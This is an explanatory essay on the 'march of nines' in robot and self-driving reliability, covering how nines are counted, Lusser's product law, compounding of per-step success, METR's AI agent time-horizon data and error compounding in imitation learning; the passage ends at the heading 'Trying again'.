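# The march of nines: from per-task success rates to deployable reliability

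## What does the march of nines claim?

The march of nines is the argument that a machine that usually succeeds still needs a lot of work before people can leave it unattended. Engineers often describe reliability by counting the nines in a success rate, so a machine that succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts at a defined task has one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. The argument holds that each extra nine takes a further large effort, so a convincing demonstration comes near the beginning of the work. The phrase became famous through self-driving cars, and people now apply the same reasoning to robots in factories, warehouses and homes.

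Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known version. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy answered that a demo that works 90 percent of the time is just the first nine. He said a second, third, fourth and fifth nine come after it, and "every single nine is a constant amount of work".

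Part of his reasoning is that a demo is much easier than a product. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto. He thought then that the product was very close. But a passenger learns little from one good ride about situations the car did not meet, and a product has to handle those too.

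He also pointed to the consequences of failure. A self-driving car that makes a mistake can injure someone, so nobody can sell one that works 90 percent of the time. Karpathy put serious software in the same class, since one error can leak the personal records of millions of people, but he excluded casual programming. The argument therefore applies less widely than the slogan suggests. He said that failures may not be as serious in many tasks and jobs, and a robot that drops a towel does far less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian.

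His estimate of the pace is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, and he offered no measurement to back it. He said that in about five years at Tesla the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", and added that he did not know the exact number. At face value, that is one nine every 20 to 30 months. But he did not say what he was counting (miles, trips, manoeuvres), and a constant amount of work per nine takes a constant number of months only if the team and its tools stay the same.

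### How to count nines

The exact definition is a logarithm:

number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − success rate)

The term in brackets is the failure rate, and the logarithm gives the number of times it has shrunk by a factor of ten. At 99 percent success the failure rate is 0.01, or 10 to the power of minus 2, which makes two nines. The formula also covers the rates in between, such as 95 percent (1.3 nines) and 98 percent (1.7 nines), which counting digits would not distinguish because each contains a single 9.

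| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 attempts | Average attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.3 | 500 | 20 |
| 98% | 1.7 | 200 | 50 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent removes 900 failures from every 10,000 attempts. The next nine removes 90, and the one after that removes 9. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same work, removing each failure takes ten times as much work as it did one nine earlier. On an ordinary percentage chart, a team adding nines at a steady rate would seem to have almost stopped improving.

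A number of nines is meaningful only when the unit is stated, and it also depends on which event counts as a failure. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, estimates in The Technium's *The March of Nines* that American drivers cause an injury about once per million miles and a death about once per 100 million. Per mile, that is six nines for injuries and eight for deaths. For injuries, the same drivers have five nines per ten-mile trip and two per year of 10,000 miles, because one driver in a hundred will cause an injury that year. As long as failures are rare, making the unit ten times longer removes one nine.

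Robot failures are often not rare, and the drop is then much harsher. The Chinese company Xiaomi has put a humanoid robot to work feeding nuts to a car assembly line. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports Xiaomi's claim of 98 percent success per operation in July 2026, up from 90.2 percent in March, with human workers at about 99. The robot's 1.7 nines per operation are close to a worker's two, but at 76 seconds per cycle an eight-hour shift holds about 379 operations, so the robot would make nearly eight errors a shift and the worker nearly four. If one error does not change the chance of the next, the robot has a 38 percent chance of an error-free hour (about 0.2 nines) and roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of an error-free shift. These are the company's own success rates, and Chip.pl rightly complains that Xiaomi has not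 explained how it counted attempts or how often a person had to step in.

People often give a number of nines without a unit. Deepu Talla, who runs robotics at the chip maker Nvidia, wants 15 nines for a surgical robot, six to eight for a self-driving car and two or three for a mobile robot in a warehouse. EE World's account of his talk, *The two problems standing between robots and the real world*, gives no unit for any of these figures. If he meant 15 nines per operation, he was asking for one failure in a quadrillion operations, which is more than 100,000 for every person alive. If he meant per millisecond of running time, he was asking for one failure in about 32,000 years, which is still severe but is something an engineer might specify for a component.

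Comparing reliability figures with different units is also misleading. Fortune (2025) held Tesla and Waymo to the standard of aviation, where 99.9999 percent of flights land without incident, or six nines per flight. For 1,000-mile flights, that is one incident per billion miles, or nine nines per mile. A car with six nines per mile would have the same 99.9999 percent figure but a thousand times as many incidents over the same distance.

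### Where the phrase comes from

Karpathy almost certainly did not coin the phrase, though some writers credit him with it. A 2026 O'Reilly Radar article on building software out of language models says he coined it from his experience at Tesla. Kelly writes in The Technium that "march of nines" has been common in high technology for many years. He describes silicon wafer makers struggling to add nines to the purity of their crystals and web hosting companies boasting of five nines of uptime. He gives no dated example, so his account is weak evidence by itself, but there are dated uses in the car industry from well before the interview.

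An earlier use of the phrase is in Electrek's *Tesla starts using ‘Supervised Full Self-Driving’ language*, which asks Tesla for data showing progress in the "march of 9s" and says that people in the autonomous vehicle industry use the expression. The article treats the word "Supervised" as new and version 12 of Tesla's driving software as recently launched. The Next Web dates the official renaming to March 2024, with version 12.3.3, so the article must come from about that time, a year and a half before Karpathy spoke to Patel.

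Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was using the phrase three years before that. On 14 April 2021 he tweeted that work on the company's driving software was a "march of 9's" toward a probability of no injury above 99.999999 percent per mile of city driving. *Tesla CEO Gaslighting Autopilot Safety Failures* (2021), a flyingpenguin blog post very hostile to Musk, quotes the tweet in full. CleanTechnica's much friendlier report, *Tesla “trying to get probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles”*, gives the same target. Musk's unit was the mile, and eight nines per mile is one injury in 100 million miles, a hundred times better than Kelly's figure for human drivers. Karpathy was running Tesla's self-driving work at the time, so either man may have picked up the phrase from the other, or both may have taken it from engineers around them.

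The idea, though not the word "march", goes back at least to the start of 2019. In Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2018 Earnings Call* (2019), Musk said that the car recognised traffic lights about 98 percent of the time and needed to reach something like 99.999 percent. In the transcript, he wants reliability of "several names", evidently a mishearing of "several nines". Both percentages are success rates for recognising one light once.

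By July 2026 Tesla had adopted the phrase. A thread on the Motley Fool's investor forum, *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety*, quotes Musk on the company's second-quarter call describing "what we call the march of nines of reliability" as the only thing really holding back the growth of its robotaxi service. He again named eight nines as the ideal, but this time gave no unit.

### Three claims under one name

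People who invoke the march of nines are usually making three claims at once, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The safest of the three claims is that small failure rates matter when a machine works a lot, which is a matter of arithmetic. 머니투데이's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다…현장서 본 패러다임 대전환* (2026) reports that Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics told a Boston trade conference in May 2026 that a one-in-a-million error happens every day in a warehouse that ships a million items a day. He added that a 90 percent success rate is meaningless for anyone who wants to deploy robots by the hundred, and that they need 99 percent or better. Accepting this claim doesn't require a view on how hard 99 percent is to reach.

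The claim that each nine is hard to achieve is about engineering, and it could be false. Practitioners who make it disagree about how much work each nine takes. Karpathy says each takes the same amount. In *The 2 a.m. problem* (Buntz, 2026), Thomas Brown, an executive at the contract manufacturer Jabil, says that getting a robot to work 80 percent of the time is straightforward and that 99.9 percent is "exponentially more difficult". Kelly reports both an equal-work version, which he calls workplace folklore, and a harsher one in which each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the last. He argues that each nine is hard because doing more of the same does not produce it. To take a service from 99.9 to 99.99 percent uptime, a company needs new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and often a new way of organising the work.

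Those versions give very different estimates of progress, as an example from *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety* shows. One contributor supposes that Tesla's software has four nines of reliability per mile and that human drivers have six. The software then goes 10,000 miles between incidents and a human goes a million, so the contributor concludes that Tesla is 1 percent of the way there. Counting in nines, as Karpathy does, puts Tesla two thirds of the way there. The harsher version matches the 1 percent figure, because if each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last, the first four take about 1 percent of the effort that all six require. Two people can therefore agree on a machine's present performance and still differ by a factor of more than sixty on how much of the work is done. None of these speakers cites the reliability data needed to tell whether effort per nine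 is constant.

The work needed for each nine may also differ between fields. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade in self-driving went on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models now provide with little extra work. Karpathy was not sure he agreed. He said the newer models are still fallible, and he did not expect them to generalise automatically. He did concede that software is far easier to change than anything that touches the physical world, such as a robot.

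The third claim is that wide deployment is therefore a long way off. Besides the other two claims, this depends on how many nines the job requires and in what unit, how many the machine has now, and how many months each one takes. In The Technium, Kelly goes straight from the cost of a nine to a forecast that fully driverless cars will not make up a third of vehicles on the road until 2036 or later. He estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far and will need at least another decade and another $25 billion. But if each nine costs the same, the remaining ones will cost another $25 billion only if Waymo has as many left to gain as it has already gained, and Kelly says only that "several" remain.

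The first two claims settle little about dates, as Musk's forecasts show. On the 2019 call where he asked for 99.999 percent on traffic lights, he also guessed that Tesla would consider full self-driving safe towards the end of that year. Getting there from 98 percent would have meant gaining 3.3 nines in under twelve months. In October, on Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), he distinguished three stages: a car that can usually make the whole trip under supervision, one that Tesla thinks is safe without supervision, and one that regulators accept. He expected Tesla to reach the second stage by the end of 2020. He understood that a working demo was not a product, but he was wrong about the speed. In July 2026, The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* put Tesla's paid robotaxi travel without a safety monitor in the car at 380,000 miles.

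Deployment is also a matter of degree. Kelly sketches a progression for self-driving in which a car at 90 percent has a minder sitting in it, a car at 99 percent has one minder at a remote desk, and at 99.9 percent one minder looks after six cars. The figures are illustrative, but cars are on the road at every stage, and each nine means fewer people watching them. Something similar may hold for robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* accepts that doing a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once, and harder still in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. It concludes that the first general-purpose robots will do low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, and its headline predicts that humanoids will come "sooner than you think".

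## How does per-step success compound over a long task?

Suppose a home robot has to clear a table with 20 objects. Each object takes one grasp and one placement, such as picking up a cup and setting it in the dishwasher, so the job has 40 steps. If the robot succeeds at 99 percent of grasps and 99 percent of placements, or two nines per step, it will clear the whole table without a failure only about two times in three.

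For the first cup, the grasp works 99 percent of the time and the placement works in 99 percent of those cases, so both work in 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 percent of attempts. Each further step multiplies this rate by 0.99, so the success rate after 40 steps is 0.99⁴⁰, or 66.9 percent.

For a task of n steps that each succeed with probability p, the general rule is:

success rate of the whole task = pⁿ

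If the steps have different success rates, the success rate of the task is the product of all of them.

The rule counts the whole job as failed if any step fails, which may be too strict for some tasks. A robot that carries on after dropping a fork would put away 19.6 of the 20 objects on average, which might satisfy its owner. In other tasks, one error carries through to every later step. O'Reilly Radar describes an exercise in which ChatGPT kept a running score through seven counting puzzles. In one run it miscounted only in the first puzzle but finished on 44 when the answer was 60. The rule also assumes that steps are independent and allows no second attempts, so a robot that can pick up the fork it dropped will do better than pⁿ.

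### Lusser's law

Reliability engineers call this product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, the German aircraft designer behind the V-1 flying bomb. In the usual story, told in *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, although their builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Lusser came in as a consultant and quickly derived the rule.

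Høyland and Rausand wrongly call Lusser a mathematician and put the V-1 under Wernher von Braun. Lusser designed the V-1, and von Braun's weapon was the rival V-2 rocket. Historians also disagree about when the law originated. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection* places it in Lusser's years on von Braun's American team, which he joined in 1953. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, places it in wartime tests of the V-2.

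American engineers were using the rule before 1953. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) considered a missile whose components are in series, so the missile fails if any one of them fails. With 50 components, each 99 percent reliable, the missile works 60 percent of the time, and with 300 it works 5 percent of the time. Mathematicians had known for more than two centuries that the probabilities of independent events multiply. Lusser's contribution was probably to get engineers to apply this to machines.

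The designers seem to have made two mistakes before arriving at the product rule. According to a textbook footnote on Technocrazed, which summarises an account by Bazovsky, they first assumed that a system would be as reliable as its weakest component, and then that its reliability would be the average of all its components. The mathematician Erich Pieruschka then helped to formulate the product rule. The footnote is second-hand, but Kopp also writes that the rule replaced a faulty "weak link" model.

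It is easy to mistake the success rate of a robot's weakest skill, or the average across its skills, for its success rate on a whole task. Suppose the table-clearing robot succeeds at 98 percent of grasps and 99.9 percent of placements. The average is just under 99 percent, but multiplying the rates over 20 grasps and 20 placements gives 65.4 percent. Perfect placements would raise that only to 66.8 percent, whereas improving grasps to 99 percent would raise it to 80.2 percent.

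### Ten times the length, one more nine

Very different robots can have almost the same chance of finishing a task:

| Success per step | Number of steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 20 | 35.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 36.8% |

In every row the number of steps is 1/(1 − p), so a robot that continued after its failures would average exactly one failure per task. Some tasks would have two or three failures and others none, and the share with none is always close to 37 percent.

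The exact limit is 1/e, or 36.8 percent, where e is the constant 2.718. To derive it, write q for the failure rate per step, so that p = 1 − q. The natural logarithm of 1 − q is very close to −q when q is small, which gives:

pⁿ = (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq)

The product nq is the average number of failures per task, and when it equals 1, the approximation gives a success rate of 1/e. For the robot with two nines per step, nq is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, and e^(−0.4) is 67.0 percent, close to the exact 66.9 percent. The approximation is less accurate when steps fail more often. At 90 percent per step, it gives a 1.8 percent chance of clearing the table, while the true figure is 1.5 percent.

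The chance of success depends almost entirely on nq, the number of steps times the failure rate per step. A task ten times longer therefore needs a failure rate ten times smaller, or one more nine per step, to have the same chance of success. The robot with two nines has a 67 percent chance of clearing one table without a failure. It needs three nines to have the same chance of clearing ten tables in a row.

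### Working backwards from the job

A buyer usually starts from the job and wants to know how good each step must be. Solving the product rule for p gives:

p = P^(1/n)

Here P is the success rate the buyer wants for the whole task. A 50-step task that must succeed 90 percent of the time needs a success rate of 99.79 percent per step. Clearing the table has 40 steps, so it needs 99.74 percent, or one failure in about 380 steps. Clearing it 99 times out of 100 requires 99.975 percent per step, or one failure in about 4,000 steps.

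When failures are rare, the nines needed per step are roughly the nines wanted for the whole task plus log₁₀(n), where n is the number of steps. For 40 steps, log₁₀(n) is 1.6, so a robot needs about 2.6 nines per step to clear the table with one nine of reliability, and about 3.6 to clear it with two.

How much more development work a longer task needs depends on the effort per nine, which is disputed. Going from clearing one object (two steps) to clearing 20 (40 steps) at the same overall success rate takes 1.3 more nines per step. If each nine takes the same work, that is a modest addition, and making the task 20 times longer again would take only another 1.3 nines. If the work grows tenfold with each nine, total effort grows in proportion to the length of the task, so clearing 20 objects takes about 20 times as much development work as clearing one.

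The inverse rule can also convert the success rate of whole attempts into an average success rate per step. Carhart reports that two of the first 18 V-2s worked, and that 75 to 80 percent of those fired at London and Antwerp worked. The rocket had about 30,000 parts. If they were all essential and equally reliable, the average part failed about once in 14,000 flights at the start and, taking the 75 percent figure, about once in 100,000 by the end.

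The average can be misleading, though, because it doesn't show which part is failing. At one stage about half of the V-2s that launched successfully broke up in the air because of an aerodynamic flaw, and finding the solution took a study with about 300 launches. After the war the Americans fired 68 captured V-2s and had 36 failures, and they established the cause of only six. Similarly, someone who knows only that a robot clears 67 tables in 100 can calculate an average of 99 percent per step, but can't tell whether to work on the grasps or the placements.

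### How far the robot gets before it fails

Another way to describe the same robot is by how long it runs before something goes wrong. Call the average number of steps up to and including the first failure E. The robot always takes at least one step. With probability p that step succeeds, and the robot is then back where it started, with E steps still to expect. So:

E = 1 + pE, which gives E = 1/(1 − p)

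At 99 percent per step, E is 100 steps, or two and a half tables. The derivation also shows that this average doesn't depend on past success. If the robot has just cleared two tables without a failure, its first failure is still 100 steps away on average.

Many runs end well before the average. To find the length at which the chance of success falls to one half, set pⁿ to 0.5 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

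At 99 percent per step, this half-success length is 69 steps, so the robot has an even chance of failing before finishing its second table. About 37 percent of runs get through 100 steps without a failure. The average run is longer than the half-success length because a few runs last for several hundred steps. For any robot that fails rarely, the half-success length is about 69 percent of the average, since ln 2 is 0.69.

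| Success per step | Table cleared without a failure | Average steps to first failure | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 10 steps | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 12.9% | 20 | 13.5 |
| 98% | 44.6% | 50 | 34 |
| 99% | 66.9% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 96.1% | 1,000 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 10,000 | 6,931 |

Each added nine raises the share of tables cleared, but by very different amounts. The second takes the robot from almost never finishing a table to finishing two in three, the third takes it to 96 percent, and the fourth adds less than four percentage points. But each nine also makes the average run ten times longer, so the fourth still matters a lot to someone who wants to leave the robot alone for hundreds of tables. At 99.99 percent per step, the average run is 250 tables.

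### What counts as a step

Nothing in the job itself fixes the number of steps at 40. An engineer could treat each object as a single step, or divide each grasp into reaching and gripping and each placement into carrying and releasing. Here is one robot, with one level of performance, under four ways of counting:

| One step is | Steps per table | Success per step | Nines per step | Whole table |
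|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole table | 1 | 66.9% | 0.5 | 66.9% |
| One object | 20 | 98.01% | 1.7 | 66.9% |
| One grasp or placement | 40 | 99% | 2 | 66.9% |
| One of four movements per object | 80 | 99.5% | 2.3 | 66.9% |

Dividing a task into more steps raises both the success rate per step and the number of steps, and the two effects cancel exactly. Carhart applied the same reasoning to a missile that may abort on no more than 5 percent of flights. With five large components, each can have a failure rate of about 1 percent, but with 50 smaller ones, the limit for each is only 0.1 percent.

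A supplier could therefore go from 1.7 nines to 2.3 without improving the robot. Multiplying figures from different sources can also mislead buyers. If a supplier quotes 98 percent success per object, multiplying that over 40 steps gives 44.6 percent, which is far too low because the 98 percent already covers both the grasp and the placement.

### Lusser's mistake about the Moon

Lusser drew too strong a conclusion from his law. In the mid-1950s he told the journalist Reid Collins that people could never go to the Moon, let alone Mars, because too much could go wrong. Lusser's daughter remembers him as equally sure that re-entry would not work. The first Moon landing took place in July 1969, six months after he died. Collins recounted the interview almost fifty years later in *Lusser's Law*, an article in The American Spectator.

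His multiplication was correct. He could use it to work out how reliable a spacecraft's parts had to be, but not whether engineers could build them, and he seems to have guessed wrong about that. People who multiply a robot's success rates and conclude that long household jobs are decades away are making the same kind of guess.

Engineers can also change the steps in a task instead of making each one more reliable. If the robot could sweep eight pieces of cutlery into a tray as reliably as it picks up one cup, the task would take 26 steps, and the success rate would rise from 66.9 to 77.0 percent with the same per-step reliability. In software, engineers can sometimes replace an unreliable step with a dependable one. The O'Reilly Radar article describes a blackjack simulation in which a language model checked whether each hand had followed the set strategy, and it wrongly rejected many that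 had. Replacing that check with a short piece of ordinary code raised the share of hands that passed from 48 to 79 percent.

Carhart gave the example of a missile with a backup guidance system. Each system works 75 percent of the time, and the second takes over if the first fails. Both fail only one time in 16, so the missile has working guidance 94 percent of the time, without any improvement to either system. He added the condition that the device that switches between them must be reliable too.

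## When does multiplying success rates give the wrong answer?

Multiplying success rates along a task works only if the steps are independent, and for robots they often aren't. The product underestimates the success rate of a robot that finds some workplaces much easier than others, or one that notices its failures and tries again. It overestimates the success rate of a robot whose small errors lead to bigger ones.

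### Easy sites and hard sites

Suppose a robot tested in many kitchens succeeds at 99 percent of steps. The product rule gives it a 36.6 percent chance of completing a 100-step task. But the 99 percent may be an average over very different kitchens. Say the robot succeeds at 99.9 percent of steps in the tidy half of the kitchens and 98.1 percent in the cluttered half. It then completes 90.5 percent of its tasks in the tidy kitchens and 14.7 percent in the cluttered ones, or 52.6 percent overall.

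The tidy kitchens gain more than the cluttered ones lose. A kitchen where the robot reaches 99.9 percent instead of 99 gains 54 percentage points on the whole task, while one where it reaches only 98.1 percent loses 22. In mathematical terms, pⁿ curves upward as p rises, so the average of pⁿ over many sites is never lower than the average p raised to the power n. The gap widens with the length of the task:

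| Steps in the task | Product rule at 99% | Tidy kitchens | Cluttered kitchens | Average over kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 14.7% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | almost 0 | 18.4% |

The success rate exceeds the product rule's estimate only when difficulty varies from one task to another. If every task had 50 easy steps and 50 hard ones, with the same two success rates, the robot would finish 36.5 percent of them, slightly fewer than the product rule predicts from the average step success rate. A robot that places objects well but grasps them poorly therefore doesn't exceed the estimate.

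Uneven difficulty also means that past success helps predict future success, which it doesn't when steps are independent. A robot that has worked for 100 steps without a failure has an 86 percent chance of being in a tidy kitchen. Among robots that get that far, the average failure rate per step is about 0.35 percent, down from 1 percent at the start, even though no robot has improved.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

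Some of the best data for testing the product rule come from METR, a research non-profit that gives AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) programming and research tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. An agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

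Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a single number per agent could explain these results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time the task would take a human, so it has a half-life like a radioactive isotope. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. He based this on the product rule, since a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

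The model predicts that the 50 percent horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1 times as long as the 80 percent horizon. Beyond 90 percent, each extra nine divides the horizon by about ten. Ord combined this with METR's finding at the time that horizons doubled every seven months, and calculated that each nine would arrive about two years after the last, which is close to Karpathy's rough pace at Tesla.

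The measured ratios of 50 percent to 80 percent horizons are larger than the 3.1 that a constant failure rate would give. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the METR paper he was analysing, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

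METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately, though. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits one S-shaped curve to an agent's results on all the tasks and reads both horizons off it. On that curve:

50 percent horizon / 80 percent horizon = 4^(1/β)

Here β is the steepness of the curve. A β of 1 gives a ratio of 4, and Opus 4.5's ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.58. The ratio depends on how quickly success falls off across the whole set of tasks, and a few results on long tasks can change it. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. METR (2026) says the error on a horizon is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for Opus 4.5.

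These problems make the 10.7 very uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of the gap. In March, METR (2026) described a fitting mistake whose correction lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. If the full 20 percent applied to Opus 4.5 and its 80 percent horizon stayed the same, the ratio would still be 8.6. The ratio is even less certain for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November.

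A ratio above 3.1 could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that has an extra parameter, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He suggested that humans are better at correcting their errors.

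This led Ord to abandon the constant half-life model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and accept that agents do better than it predicts on long tasks and worse on short ones.

But the same curve can also arise as it did in the kitchens. The failure rate among the surviving robots fell from 1 percent to 0.35 percent only because the robots in cluttered kitchens had dropped out. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the ratio is 4 or more. Opus 4.5's results are therefore compatible with the product rule holding on every individual task.

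There is direct evidence that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that when METR ran the same agent repeatedly on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent.

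Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the 80 percent horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for tasks drawn at random, because the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the mixture, since they fit it to every run. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, because many of those times were only estimates.

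Repeated runs can help distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from uneven difficulty. If each task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same failure rate per minute. If the rate falls during the task, the two successes are less likely than the single one, and if it rises, they are more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model.

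For the five strongest agents in METR's older dataset, results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer dataset, nine of the ten strongest agents showed a rising rate across all tasks, but none did on the tasks that people had completed while being timed. The test also needs assumptions that Zhao says cannot be checked with the data. A rising rate could just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans.

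A cleaner test is to vary the length of a task while keeping the kind of work the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 such runs. The product rule's curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which supports multiplying when the difficulty is uniform. In the other eight, agents typically stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, so extrapolating from short tasks would have greatly overestimated success on longer ones.

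This matters most for people who need two or more nines. With a constant failure rate, the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon, and with k at 0.6 it is about 1/1,160. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes would have a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes in the first case and about 15 seconds in the second. Ord says that the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's, and that the data don't show which curve is right. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

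### Errors that lead to more errors

Engineers often train robots by imitation. A person does the task many times, and the policy learns to copy the person's action in each situation. People who are good at a task rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the robot grips a cup at a slightly odd angle, it may face a situation that no recording covers. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the recorded situations.

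The table-clearing robot, with its 99 percent success per step, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one successful step in 100 leaves something slightly out of place, and that from then on the robot succeeds at only 90 percent of steps. Its chance of clearing the table falls from 66.9 to 50.1 percent. Testers who reset the scene before every grasp would still measure 99 percent, because they would never see the robot work in a scene it had disturbed.

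Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. A policy chooses actions many times a second, so a task has far more decisions than steps. Call the number of decisions T, and call the chance of a wrong decision in a familiar situation ε. The argument has three stages:

- Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations like those in its training data, so its chance of making any mistake at all is at most Tε.
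- After that mistake, there is no guarantee about its behaviour, and it could get every remaining decision wrong. That is at most T mistakes.
- The average number of mistakes per task is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 100,000 familiar situations makes 600 decisions in a one-minute task. If its mistakes were independent, it would average 0.006 mistakes per task, but the worst-case bound is 3.6. In a ten-minute task, the average for independent mistakes rises tenfold to 0.06, while the bound rises a hundredfold to 360.

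The bound is a worst case, and many real tasks are more forgiving. A robot that reaches a millimetre too far to the left will usually still pick up the cup. Compounding doesn't make the first mistake more likely, but it matters because the robot could have survived many first mistakes if no others had followed.

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations and let it run, sometimes sharing control with the expert. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include the odd angles and near misses, and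 the right response to each.

Training on the situations a policy itself reaches can lower the upper bound on its error from one that grows with T² to one that grows roughly with T, as independent mistakes do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger, which trains this way, on a 3D racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both. Crashes in these simulations did no damage, but a physical robot has to actually get into bad situations, and an expert has to be there to label them.

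The T² bound also treats each decision as either right or wrong, which suits a game with a few buttons. A robot arm chooses continuous quantities such as speeds and angles, so its policy is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small errors can compound even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance die away by themselves. Even with a smooth and predictable expert, a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations can have an error on the task that exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

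Roughly speaking, demonstrations that stay close to the right path don't show how to get back to it. A policy can match the expert almost perfectly on the path and still enlarge a small deviation from it. If each decision enlarged the deviation by 10 percent, an error of 0.1 mm would grow to almost 12 mm after 50 decisions.

The theorem has exceptions, and several are common in robotics. It does not cover demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out, so showing the robot a wide range of situations can help. It also does not cover policies that are not smooth, that take past situations into account, or whose randomness depends strongly on the situation. Two popular designs can fall into these categories: action chunking, where the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at once, and diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing random noise. Experiments by Simchowitz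 and his co-authors support the benefits of such designs. The theorem concerns what demonstrations alone can guarantee, so a particular robot on a particular task may do much better.

### Trying again

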